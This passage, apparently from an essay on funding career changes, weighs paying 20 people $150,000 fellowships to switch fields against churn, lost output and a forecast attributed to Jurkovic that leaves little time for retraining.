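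Paying people to change field is the measure most likely to cause churn, because easier moves tempt people to switch after every forecast. A year's fellowship at $150,000 for each of 20 people would also cost $3 million, and the recipients would give up whatever they would have achieved in their old jobs. The money probably does the most good when it goes to newcomers and people whose projects have just ended, and an introduction to somebody in the new field may help them as much as the stipend. On Jurkovic's forecast, though, a year of retraining would end after the decisions he cares about, so only a few weeks' training followed by a job with a group that is already campaigning would be useful.
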